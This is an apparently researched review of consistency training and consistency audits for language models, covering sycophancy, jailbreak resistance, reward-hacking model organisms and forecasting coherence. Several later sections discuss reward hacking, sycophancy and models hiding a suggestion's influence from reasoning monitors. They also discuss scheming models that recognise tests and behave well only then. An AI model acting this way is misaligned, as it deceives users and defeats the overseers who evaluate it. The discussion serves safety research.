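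In an example from Irpan and colleagues, the neutral prompt is "What is 2+2?" and the biased prompt adds that a maths expert usually answers 5. The original model answers the neutral prompt, say with "4", and BCT then trains it to give the same answer to the biased prompt. With $\pi_{\theta_0}$ for the original model and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, the loss in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) becomes, for one pair of prompts,

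$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta)=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{biased}}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{neutral}}).$$

Averaged over many sampled answers, this loss is lowest when the model responds to the biased prompt exactly as the original model responded to the neutral one.

ACT compares activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads. It penalises the squared distance between the activations on the biased prompt and the original model's activations on the neutral prompt, measured over the final words the two prompts share.

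### Reliably right or reliably wrong

Suppose a user asks two models for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which is 6. The table shows how often each model answers correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 95% | 5% |
| The user suggests 6 | 99% | 80% |
| The user suggests 8 | 20% | 1% |
| Either suggestion, after BCT | 95% | 5% |

Both models are sycophantic at first, because the user's suggestion changes their answers. If BCT works perfectly, neither is sycophantic afterwards. Model A now resists the wrong suggestion. Model B used to accept the right answer 80 percent of the time when the user supplied it, but now it is wrong 95 percent of the time even with that help.

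An audit that varied the suggestion would find disagreement in both models before training and none in either afterwards. Training removes the sycophancy in both, but Model B still can't do the calculation, and the disagreement that was a sign of this is gone.

The outcome is different again if the training targets are sycophantic. If a developer samples the model's replies to "I think it's 8. Is that right?" as targets and the model usually agrees, most of the examples will teach it to agree.

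### Gains on sycophancy and jailbreaks

The first results were encouraging. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to ignore one kind of biasing cue. On tasks outside the training set, this reduced biased reasoning from that cue by 86 percent. It also reduced the effect of other kinds of cue, which the training had not included, by 37 percent on average. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model would handle biases that nobody has thought of.

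Irpan and colleagues tested four of Google's open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. BCT and ACT were about equally good at stopping the models from choosing wrong answers that a user had suggested. BCT did so without lowering accuracy on the same questions when the user suggested no answer.

An experiment on the smallest model supports the idea behind ACT. The researchers copied its activations on the neutral prompt into its processing of the biased one, at every layer. The share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49 to 86 percent. ACT, which tries to train this effect into the model, reached 64 percent.

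They also trained against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. On one test, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Averaged over two tests of each kind, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time against the model trained with BCT, and the model answered 75.5 percent of the harmless requests. With ACT, the figures were 38.1 and 88.3 percent.

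For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues used only requests that the model refused when they were asked directly but answered when they were disguised, so every training target was a refusal. They warn that without such a filter, the training could make a model "consistently unsafe". The filter requires someone to decide which of the original answers are good, so the method still depends on outside judgement.

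In one Gemma model, BCT made the answers to the two prompts more similar but moved the activations on those prompts further apart. Agreement between the answers therefore did not mean that the model processed the prompts alike.

### 108 models trained to misbehave

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, asked what happens when the starting model is misaligned. Their study, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They made 108 model organisms with four faults:

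| Fault | Training that induced it | Average rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: scoring well without doing the task as intended | About 1,000 examples of such exploits | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment: broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training | 3,000 examples of risky financial advice | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation: relying on a misleading shortcut | Restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance went with positive ratings | 40.3% |
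| Sycophancy | About 20 examples in which the user gives a correct common divisor and the model confirms it | 77.6% |

They then applied seven methods. Five of these produce new training examples from the organism's own answers to held-out prompts:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding writes three answers with different decoding procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
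- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the organism's answer in another format, either step-by-step reasoning or JSON.
- Self-refinement asks the organism to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding asks the organism to grade its answer from 0 to 5, and trains on the answer with the grade attached.

The other two methods were BCT and ACT. The researchers measured each fault before and after training. The table gives the average change in percentage points, so negative numbers mean less misalignment.

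| | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
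| Runs in which the fault decreased | 111 of 175 | 115 of 160 | 86 of 173 | 43 of 174 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, sycophancy mostly rose, and spurious correlations showed no overall direction.

The averages for the first five methods come from the paper's full table of effects by fault and method, which covers models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The main text gives smaller reductions in reward hacking (21.5 points for diverse decoding and 9.9 for self-refinement), apparently because those figures include the 70-billion-parameter models. The averages for ACT and BCT come from a separate table for those methods, and the bottom row comes from the paper's statistical tests, which include every model size. The paper reports 602 runs in total, but the bottom row adds up to 682 because the tables list 80 runs each for ACT and BCT, while the paper's total counts 80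 for the two together.

Results varied widely between runs. The 27.7-point reduction from diverse decoding had a standard deviation of 28.6. Six effects on individual faults remained statistically significant after correction for 28 comparisons: ACT and BCT each reduced both reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and self-confidence and ACT each increased sycophancy.

To measure emergent misalignment, another AI model scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. In a separate check, the share of answers below 40 fell by 6.7 percentage points, but the share below 20 fell by only 1.6, so most of the reduction came from borderline answers scoring between 20 and 40.

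The results also depended on model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the five example-producing methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, and reduced emergent misalignment in all ten, by 22.2 points on average. This is weak evidence about large models in general, because each of the two large models had only one organism per fault, but it is a reason not to rely on the results from small models.

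Reducing one fault did not make a model safer overall. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark where higher scores mean more help with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. The main text correctly describes this as greater compliance with harmful requests, although one appendix calls it improved safety.

### Why sycophancy rose here and fell elsewhere

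Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the earlier results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which usually answered neutral prompts without sycophancy, so training spread those good answers. The organisms were already sycophantic, and their own answers often contained that fault.

This explains the five methods that train on the organism's own answers better than it explains BCT and ACT. In the paper's example of a neutral prompt for those two, the user only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and makes no suggestion for the organism to agree with.

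Damage to the models may be part of the explanation. After ACT and BCT, models averaged 0.28 and 0.26 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with four options per question, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The other methods averaged about 0.52. The extent of the damage is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by model implies an average of only 0.33 for the same runs.

A damaged model could produce the pattern in the table. A model that can no longer write working code would fail a programming task instead of cheating on it, which would lower the measured rate of reward hacking. In the sycophancy test, an AI judge had to choose between "agreed" and "corrected", so it may have counted a garbled reply that corrected nothing as agreement.

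The implementation also differed in that, according to the paper's appendix, its version of BCT matches next-token probabilities where the ends of the two prompts overlap, instead of training on a complete sampled answer. The two prompts in the common-divisor example share almost no closing words. The increase in sycophancy from BCT was also not statistically significant, since sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs.

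Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant, also mattered. The five example-producing methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but changed it by −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The base version accounts for about 4.0 points of the 4.1-point average rise across all five smaller models, so the other four barely changed on average. Developers may therefore see little effect on sycophancy when they apply these methods to finished assistants, but they have more reason to worry when they apply them to base models.

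### What selection can and cannot explain

Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned. Africa and Mani also prove that keeping the highest-scoring of several samples increases misalignment if $\eta$ rises with the score and reduces it if $\eta$ falls. When $\eta$ rises, drawing more samples can only strengthen the effect.

The proof uses the fact that the highest of $k$ scores tends to be higher than a single score. The probability that the selected answer is misaligned is the average of $\eta$ at that highest score. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user, the other half correct the user, and the answers that agree always score higher. The highest-scoring of three answers is then a correction only if all three are, so it agrees with the user $1-0.5^3=87.5$ percent of the time. If the scores are unrelated to agreement, the figure stays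 at 50 percent for any number of samples.

The organisms mostly resembled the second case. Across the range of scores, the rate of misalignment usually varied by less than 10 points. Removing selection also made little difference. In tests of reward hacking on Llama 3.1 8B, using one sample with no selection worked best for self-rewarding and diverse decoding. For self-confidence, it worked nearly as well as the best setting. Diverse decoding increased reward hacking when it chose between two or four samples.

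The source of the answers mattered more. Replacing half of the training answers with ones from a 70-billion-parameter model shrank the reduction in reward hacking from 24.9 to 2.4. The same table reports a reduction of 39.0 from a starting rate of 22.78 percent, which is impossible if the figures are percentage points, so only the ordering of these results is reliable.

Greedy self-training served as a control with no consistency mechanism. The organism wrote one answer to each prompt by always taking the most probable token, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those answers. Reward hacking fell in 70 percent of runs and emergent misalignment in 80 percent, about as often as with the consistency methods. So for these faults, much of the benefit seems to come from training on the model's own answers to new prompts, whether or not anything makes those answers agree. Diverse decoding, however,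 reduced reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the control on matched runs.

Greedy self-training, the control, lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points on average, while four of the five example-producing methods raised it. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that selection or refinement contributes to sycophancy. But only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control on matched runs, and the control always took the most probable token, while most of the other methods sampled at random. The curves were also flat for sycophancy, which is evidence against selection by score as a cause. Self-refinement raised sycophancy the most of the five, but the proof doesn't apply to it because it doesn't select by score.

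The researchers propose that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. They compared the training answers that 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models wrote for the same prompts. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where most answers followed one template of agreement and praise. This result fits the proposal, but the comparison measures how much two models differ, not how stable one model's behaviour is when the situation changes.

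The pattern was similar when an outside reward model selected the samples instead. Sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, though by only 1.5 points on average. Commercial training commonly uses reward models to select samples, so the question matters beyond methods called "consistency training".

### Looking for knowledge with a consistency loss

Researchers can also use a consistency loss to read a model without changing it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find what a model internally represents as true, even where its output is false. CCS writes out a yes/no question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the model's activations for both versions. A probe, a small function with its own adjustable weights, then turns each set of activations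 into a probability that the version is true.

Call these probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training adjusts the probe to minimise, on average over many questions,

$$\bigl(p^+ + p^- - 1\bigr)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is the square of the negation residual. The second penalizes answering 0.5 to everything, which leaves no residual but gives a loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and 1 and 0 give zero. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has this structure and that few other features inside a model are likely to share it.

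Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property of the question instead of whether the answer is true. For example, a probe could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it has an odd number. Its loss would be zero on every question, but its answers would depend only on the word count.

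A second theorem extends this to probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves both terms of the loss unchanged, so one can swap them on any chosen questions and change any trained probe's answers without changing its loss.

These theorems show that bad probes exist, but not that training will find them. A simple probe may not be able to represent a property like word count, and truth may be the most prominent feature that fits. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, in which CCS found features other than knowledge.

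*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers an explanation for why a random word can affect a probe even when it is added to both versions of a question. The network may combine the word with another feature, for instance by representing whether exactly one of the two is present, and the combination can differ between the versions. The paper's partial remedy is to remove such distracting features from the activations before training the probe. This can make truth easier to find, but the loss is still symmetric, so a low loss doesn't prove that the probe has found it.

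### The case for training on relations between answers

In their paper *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train for consistency far more widely. Ordinary training scores each reply separately, so it may miss sycophancy. Each reply can look reasonable, and the sycophancy appears only when someone compares replies to users with different opinions. They put paraphrase sensitivity, incomplete logical inference and inaccurate self-description in the same class of problem.

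They define a function $\phi$ that equals 0 when related prompts get properly related answers and −1 when they don't. For paraphrases, the answers should have the same meaning. For two statements that contradict each other, the model should not call both true. A developer can add this to the ordinary training objective $J$:

$$\max_\theta\;\Bigl(J(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

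where $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. A stricter version would consider only models that satisfy every constraint, and another moves the model towards the nearest consistent set of answers.

The practical argument is that checking whether two answers agree is often easier than writing the right one. A language model can do much of the checking and can also write the related prompts. Pres and colleagues want to apply this approach to what models report about themselves. For example, training could enforce agreement between a model's report that it would refuse a certain request and its actual response to that request.

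They acknowledge that a useless model can satisfy consistency alone, for example by being so cautious that it never asserts anything it could contradict, so they keep $J$ in the formula. They also accept that rigid consistency could harm tasks in which the right answer depends on context. Their example of calibration needs known correct answers, because a model's stated success rate has to match how often it is right.

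A more ambitious proposal makes coherence a consequence of what the model learns to compute. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues described the design in 2025. The aim is to approximate Bayesian inference over possible theories $T$ of the data $D$:

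$$P(q\mid D)=\sum_T P(q\mid T,D)\,P(T\mid D),\qquad P(T\mid D)\propto P(D\mid T)\,P(T).$$

A theory gets more weight if it was plausible beforehand and predicts the data well, and the answer to a question $q$ is the weighted average of the theories' answers. If a network computed this exactly, all its answers would come from one probability distribution and so be coherent. A real network can only approximate it, so incoherent answers would reveal some of its errors. Coherent answers would not show that the theories or their weights were good.

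### Training against a bettor

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) turned the Dutch book into a training objective. Arbitrage here means a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices. The argument begins with a case in which ordinary training produces incoherence even when it succeeds completely.

Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts of the training text. The first always asserts a certain statement and writes formally 70 percent of the time. The second always denies it and writes formally 30 percent of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the statement a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one. If the model trades at these probabilities, a bettor can ask informally and pay 30 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the statement is true, then ask formally and sell the ticket back for 70 cents. The bettor keeps 40 cents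 whether the statement is true or false. A larger model would not remove the gap, because both probabilities correctly predict what the authors would write.

The model is right to treat style as evidence of who wrote a text, but this causes a problem when a user's choice of style has nothing to do with whether the statement is true. The ordinary training loss has no term that compares the two contexts, so Dragonevskiy added one that measures the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats.

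In the first experiment, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the median profit on negations fell to 0.003 per unit staked, compared with 0.331 after training on factual questions alone. But in two of the four runs, the answers stayed coherent while accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance. Inspection showed that a model could be coherent without being accurate by answering 0.5 to everything, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

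Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on statements with known answers and kept the best checkpoint from each run. Eight of ten runs remained stable:

| | Facts only | Facts and Brier penalty | Facts, Brier penalty and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit across formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

All of the improvement across formats came from the bettor. On negations, the Brier penalty alone cut the median profit by a factor of about 2.4, and adding the bettor cut the remaining profit by a factor of about 80. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8 percent with the full method and 83.2 percent with facts alone. This successful version relied on labels, since the known answers tied the coherent probabilities to the truth.

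For comparison, Dragonevskiy repaired the original model's answers by projection, without training. This raised accuracy on pairs of negations from 52.7 to 61.2 percent and lowered it on paraphrases from 50.0 to 46.8 percent.

The method was less stable in a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed, though none of four later runs with adjusted settings did. Low incoherence is also hard to interpret. Before this training, the same model's median violation was close to zero on the planned measure, but the model was almost certain of nearly every answer. Part of its apparent coherence came from extreme answers that happened to fit together.

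### Passing the trained check

A model trained to pass one consistency check may learn only that check. In ArbitrageForecaster, repairing one relation can fail to fix others. Dragonevskiy tested a narrower version of this problem in a second model family by changing the wording of the negations. The median profit was 0.0000076 with the wording used in training and 0.0052 with new wording, which is almost 700 times higher but still 24 times lower than in the control. Most of the improvement carried over to the new wording, but the result on the trained wording greatly overstated the model's coherence.

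Training on whole responses creates another risk. BCT teaches a model to reproduce its neutral response, including any written reasoning. The model could learn to stop mentioning the user's suggestion before it stops following it, and anyone monitoring the reasoning would then lose a useful sign that the suggestion influenced the response. Africa and Mani describe rate matching, the method in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, as a response to this risk. It requires only that a behaviour occur equally often on the related prompts and doesn't constrain the wording of each response.

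The most serious objection is that training for consistency could produce a policy that is stable and unsafe. In an appendix on safety, Pres and colleagues consider training a model to be consistent across many contexts and over long periods. An efficient way for the model to satisfy so many constraints is to represent what it is and how it tends to behave. This self-model could help it recognise when someone is testing it. If its aims are bad, it could then behave well during tests and pursue those aims elsewhere.

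They reply that a consistent model should be easier to oversee. A model trained to describe itself faithfully might report an intention to deceive, and a deceptive strategy becomes harder to maintain as the checks cover more situations. They also want to test any model trained this way for deception and situational awareness, and they warn that human judges may reward explanations that merely sound plausible.

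The reply depends on the checks including situations in which the model behaves badly. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test and describes itself as well behaved. Its description matches its behaviour on every test, so $\phi$ is at its maximum and there is nothing for training to correct. If the tests do catch a mismatch, the model can remove it either by behaving better or by recognising tests more reliably, and the formula rewards both equally.

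No experiment here shows which would happen. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model hides its aims while appearing to cooperate. They expect scheming to be coherent and goal-directed. If so, consistency training may strengthen it, as it may strengthen sycophancy. They advise developers to reduce stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and to repeat their safety tests afterwards at the scale they intend to deploy.

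## Auditing probability judgments without an answer key

To audit a model for incoherence, a tester needs to know how the questions are logically related, but not their right answers. This makes the method useful for forecasts that nobody can score for years, and for tasks where a model outperforms every human who might judge it.

### Running an audit

An audit has four steps:

1. Write a set of questions with known logical relations.
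2. Put each question to the model in a new session, with the same background information every time.
3. Measure how far the answers are from the nearest coherent set.
4. Repeat or reword some questions to find out how much of the violation is random variation.

The safest way to ensure that questions are related as intended is to define them by formula. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns on a stock into four ranges and asked about combinations of ranges, so the relations followed from the definitions. Paleka and colleagues wanted ordinary forecasting questions, which have no such formula, so they used a language model to write them. The model combined existing questions into new ones, for instance by joining two with "and". It also scored how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid combinations such as SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. It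 then rejected sets in which the intended relation failed, such as a question paired with a "negation" whose detailed rules were not the exact opposite of the original's.

An audit that assumes the wrong relation between questions can flag coherent probabilities as incoherent. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting benchmark from prediction-market events, each containing one or more yes/no questions. Only one team can win a basketball championship, so the teams' probabilities can't sum to more than 1. But a president can meet many leaders in a year, so the probabilities of meeting each of ten leaders could sum to 5 without contradiction.

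Every question in a set also needs to give the model the same role. Andrews suggests fixing one, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

Testers disagree about whether sensitivity to wording counts as incoherence. Andrews counts it because the question is the same however it is worded. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, treats it as noise and subtracts it. Both this noise and the remaining incoherence affect someone who asks a question once, but averaging over several wordings reduces only the noise. An audit without reworded questions can't distinguish the two. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study of Jev and cite another audit in which negating a question caused no larger violations than rewording it.

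### Why each question needs its own session

A model that sees a statement and its negation together can give one 0.7 and the other 0.3 by subtraction, even if it would have given the negation a different probability on its own. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, point out that models shown all the candidate answers at once can satisfy coherence "via simple arithmetic", so the tester learns little from seeing coherent probabilities.

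Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe a model that can't identify Kang Ji-hwan. Asked in separate sessions, it may give 60 percent to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60 percent to the claim that he was born in 1990. They attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that mentioning a claim makes the model more confident in it, especially when it has little information about the subject. They had the language model Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Its total confidence across rival answers was higher on average when its own answer was wrong, so contradictory ratings were some evidence of an error.

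In another test, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash listed candidate answers with a confidence for each. The researchers kept the candidates but discarded the confidences, then asked the models about each candidate separately and rescaled the results. Calibration error fell from 0.338 to 0.213 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.535 to 0.208 for Gemini. The models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones hardly changed, so the gain came mainly from correcting the overall level of confidence.

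Asking the questions in separate sessions matches how people use these systems, since different users ask related questions without seeing each other's answers. Still, Wang and Stengel-Eskin concede that the two answers of 60 percent may not be strictly irrational, because each depends on different information, namely which year the user mentioned. A year in a real user's question might be a clue to the birth date, but in an audit the tester mentions both years only to run the test, so neither mention is evidence.

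### From chess engines to bail decisions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave the method its present form in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted to test models whose answers no human could check. If the true answers to two questions must satisfy a rule, and the model's answers break it, at least one of the model's answers is wrong.

One audit tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person, so a human can't tell whether its evaluation of a position is correct. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning, so the evaluation should stay the same. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions. Other checks also found rare but severe errors. In one position from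 a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it gave Black no chance.

The number of failures found depends on how the tester searches. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to increase the disagreement, found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on random questions is therefore weak evidence about the worst cases.

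Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models of the time on forecasting. The table gives the share of tests in which the violation, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.2.

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Steady trends, such as sports records that can only improve | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

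The newer model did much better on the simple checks, but only slightly better on Bayes' rule, which links four answers. Randomness explained little of the inconsistency, since the researchers found less than a fifth as many large violations when they asked the identical question four times as when they paraphrased it.

They then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large violations of negation fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but the other checks did not improve. Large violations of paraphrase rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8 to 68.6 percent, though the researchers treat the Bayes' rule increase as insignificant.

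The same logic applies where people disagree about the right answer. Researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, then asked again after altering the defendants' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. We can tell that something is wrong there without agreeing on who should get bail.

### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

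Paleka and colleagues extended the method to ten checks and asked whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They tested 2024 models such as GPT-4o, so the scores are now of historical interest. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed more than half of the negation and paraphrase tests.

They measured violations with the simulated market described earlier, in which a trader profits by moving incoherent prices to coherent ones. If a forecaster gives $p$ to a statement and $q$ to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

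$$V(p,q)=-2\log\Bigl(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\Bigr).$$

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a test. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give a profit of about 0.057, although their sum is also off from 1 by 0.1. The logarithm gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1, which is useful because the difference between a 1 percent risk and an 11 percent risk usually matters more than the difference between 50 and 60 percent.

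The researchers had two sets of questions with known outcomes, 242 from forecasting platforms and 1,000 based on news articles. For each check, they computed the correlation across forecasters between the average profit and the Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything would pass.

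| Check | Rule | Platforms | News | Does 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get equal answers | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
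| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
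| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The last column may explain part of the pattern. On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster would fail by always answering 0.5 have the three highest correlations. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass the other seven that way, so passing them is weaker evidence of knowledge. The explanation is incomplete, since the "but" check has a correlation of only 0.20 on the platform questions.

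The individual correlations are also uncertain. The published charts show 14 forecasters for the platform questions and 12 for the news questions, and several are the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. With 12 forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 could easily arise even if the true value were zero, so it does not show that consistency on negation makes forecasts worse. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.92, although it is the highest of ten.

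A more serious problem is that better models tend to do better at everything. Paleka and colleagues tested this using the error rate on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with no forecasting questions. This error rate correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, almost as strongly as the profit measure combining all ten checks (0.62 and 0.49). The conditional check had a clearly stronger correlation than MMLU on both sets.

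If consistency and accuracy were closely linked causally, changing one should change the other. The results for ArbitrageForecaster showed that making a model's answers more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports the opposite test, which trained Qwen3-8B for accuracy with reinforcement learning on forecasts and measured its consistency before and after on Paleka and colleagues' questions. The average profit, which measures inconsistency, fell by 15 percent overall, by 75 percent on the "and" check and by 67 percent on the consequence check, but rose by 46 percent on negation. Training a model to forecast well can therefore improve most kinds of consistency while making one of the simplest worse.

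### Fifteen models betting on stock returns

Each of the ten checks tests one rule. Andrews and Sarkar instead used the linear program described earlier to compute the largest guaranteed profit over a whole set of events. This single number covers every rule that applies to the set.

The test used 50 trading days in late 2025 and two stocks for each day. The model received each stock's returns over the previous 60 days, without its name, and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range or combination of ranges. Four ranges allow 14 such questions, excluding the impossible event and the certain one.

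All 15 models were incoherent. The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Differences in profit were statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, and differences in Brier score for 32. This is probably partly because nobody can predict one-day stock returns well, so Brier scores depend mostly on luck, whereas contradictions can be detected whatever the market does.

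The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. As in the 2024 study, general ability is a confound, because a generally better model could rank higher on both. Some models were also trained on data from after the test dates, which may have included the outcomes. This could improve their Brier scores, but it would not invalidate the profit as a measure of incoherence.

The projection theorem guarantees a small part of the link. For Mistral Small 3.2, an average profit of 0.1994 over 14 answers implies that repair would lower the Brier score by at least 0.1994²/14, or about 0.003. For GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed improvement is practically zero.

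The choice of events also affects the result. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, the profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024 from an average of 0.0021. Adding events cannot lower the profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. Sets with more closely linked events still produced more incoherence. A model that looks coherent on a few loosely related questions may therefore do worse on a larger set of closely linked ones.

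Random variation was not the main cause. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95 percent of the time, and averaging the repetitions helped only a little.

### Irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar then added a short personal note to every question. In one note the user had drunk coffee that morning, in another the user felt optimistic, and a third read, "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the notes caused a statistically significant increase in incoherence, and the largest increase was roughly tenfold. The two largest came from the optimistic note and from one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent.

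A simple bias could produce an effect of this size. Suppose the gut feeling moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. An event's probability then rises from 0.4 to 0.43, and the probability of its negation rises from 0.6 to 0.61. The two now sum to 1.04, which guarantees a bettor a profit of 0.02, about ten times the original average. Neither answer looks odd on its own, but the same note accompanied both questions, and a feeling that an event is 70 percent likely can't sensibly raise the probability of both the event and its opposite.

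Relevant information could also increase incoherence. Supplying the number of past returns in each range made the answers more coherent, but telling the model to count them itself made the answers much less coherent, perhaps because it could miscount differently in each session. Adding a news headline about the company also raised the profit. Auditing a bare question therefore does not test a deployed system whose prompt includes instructions and news.

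### Fourteen questions in one prompt

Putting all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt reduced the guaranteed profit almost to zero, about the amount rounding would produce. Asking about each event together with its complement also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers less coherent.

The model needs only four numbers to answer all 14 questions. Suppose it assigns the four ranges probabilities of 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15. The probability of a return in either middle range is then 0.70, and the probability of a return above the lowest range is 0.85. The answers are coherent because each is a sum of the same four probabilities. They would also be coherent if the probabilities were 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which would be a terrible forecast for most stocks.

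Whether the joint prompt repairs the model's beliefs or only its answers depends partly on what "belief" means for a language model. Either way, the prompt does not change the model's weights, so whatever produced the contradiction is still there, and someone who asks a single question in a new session will get the same kind of answer as before.

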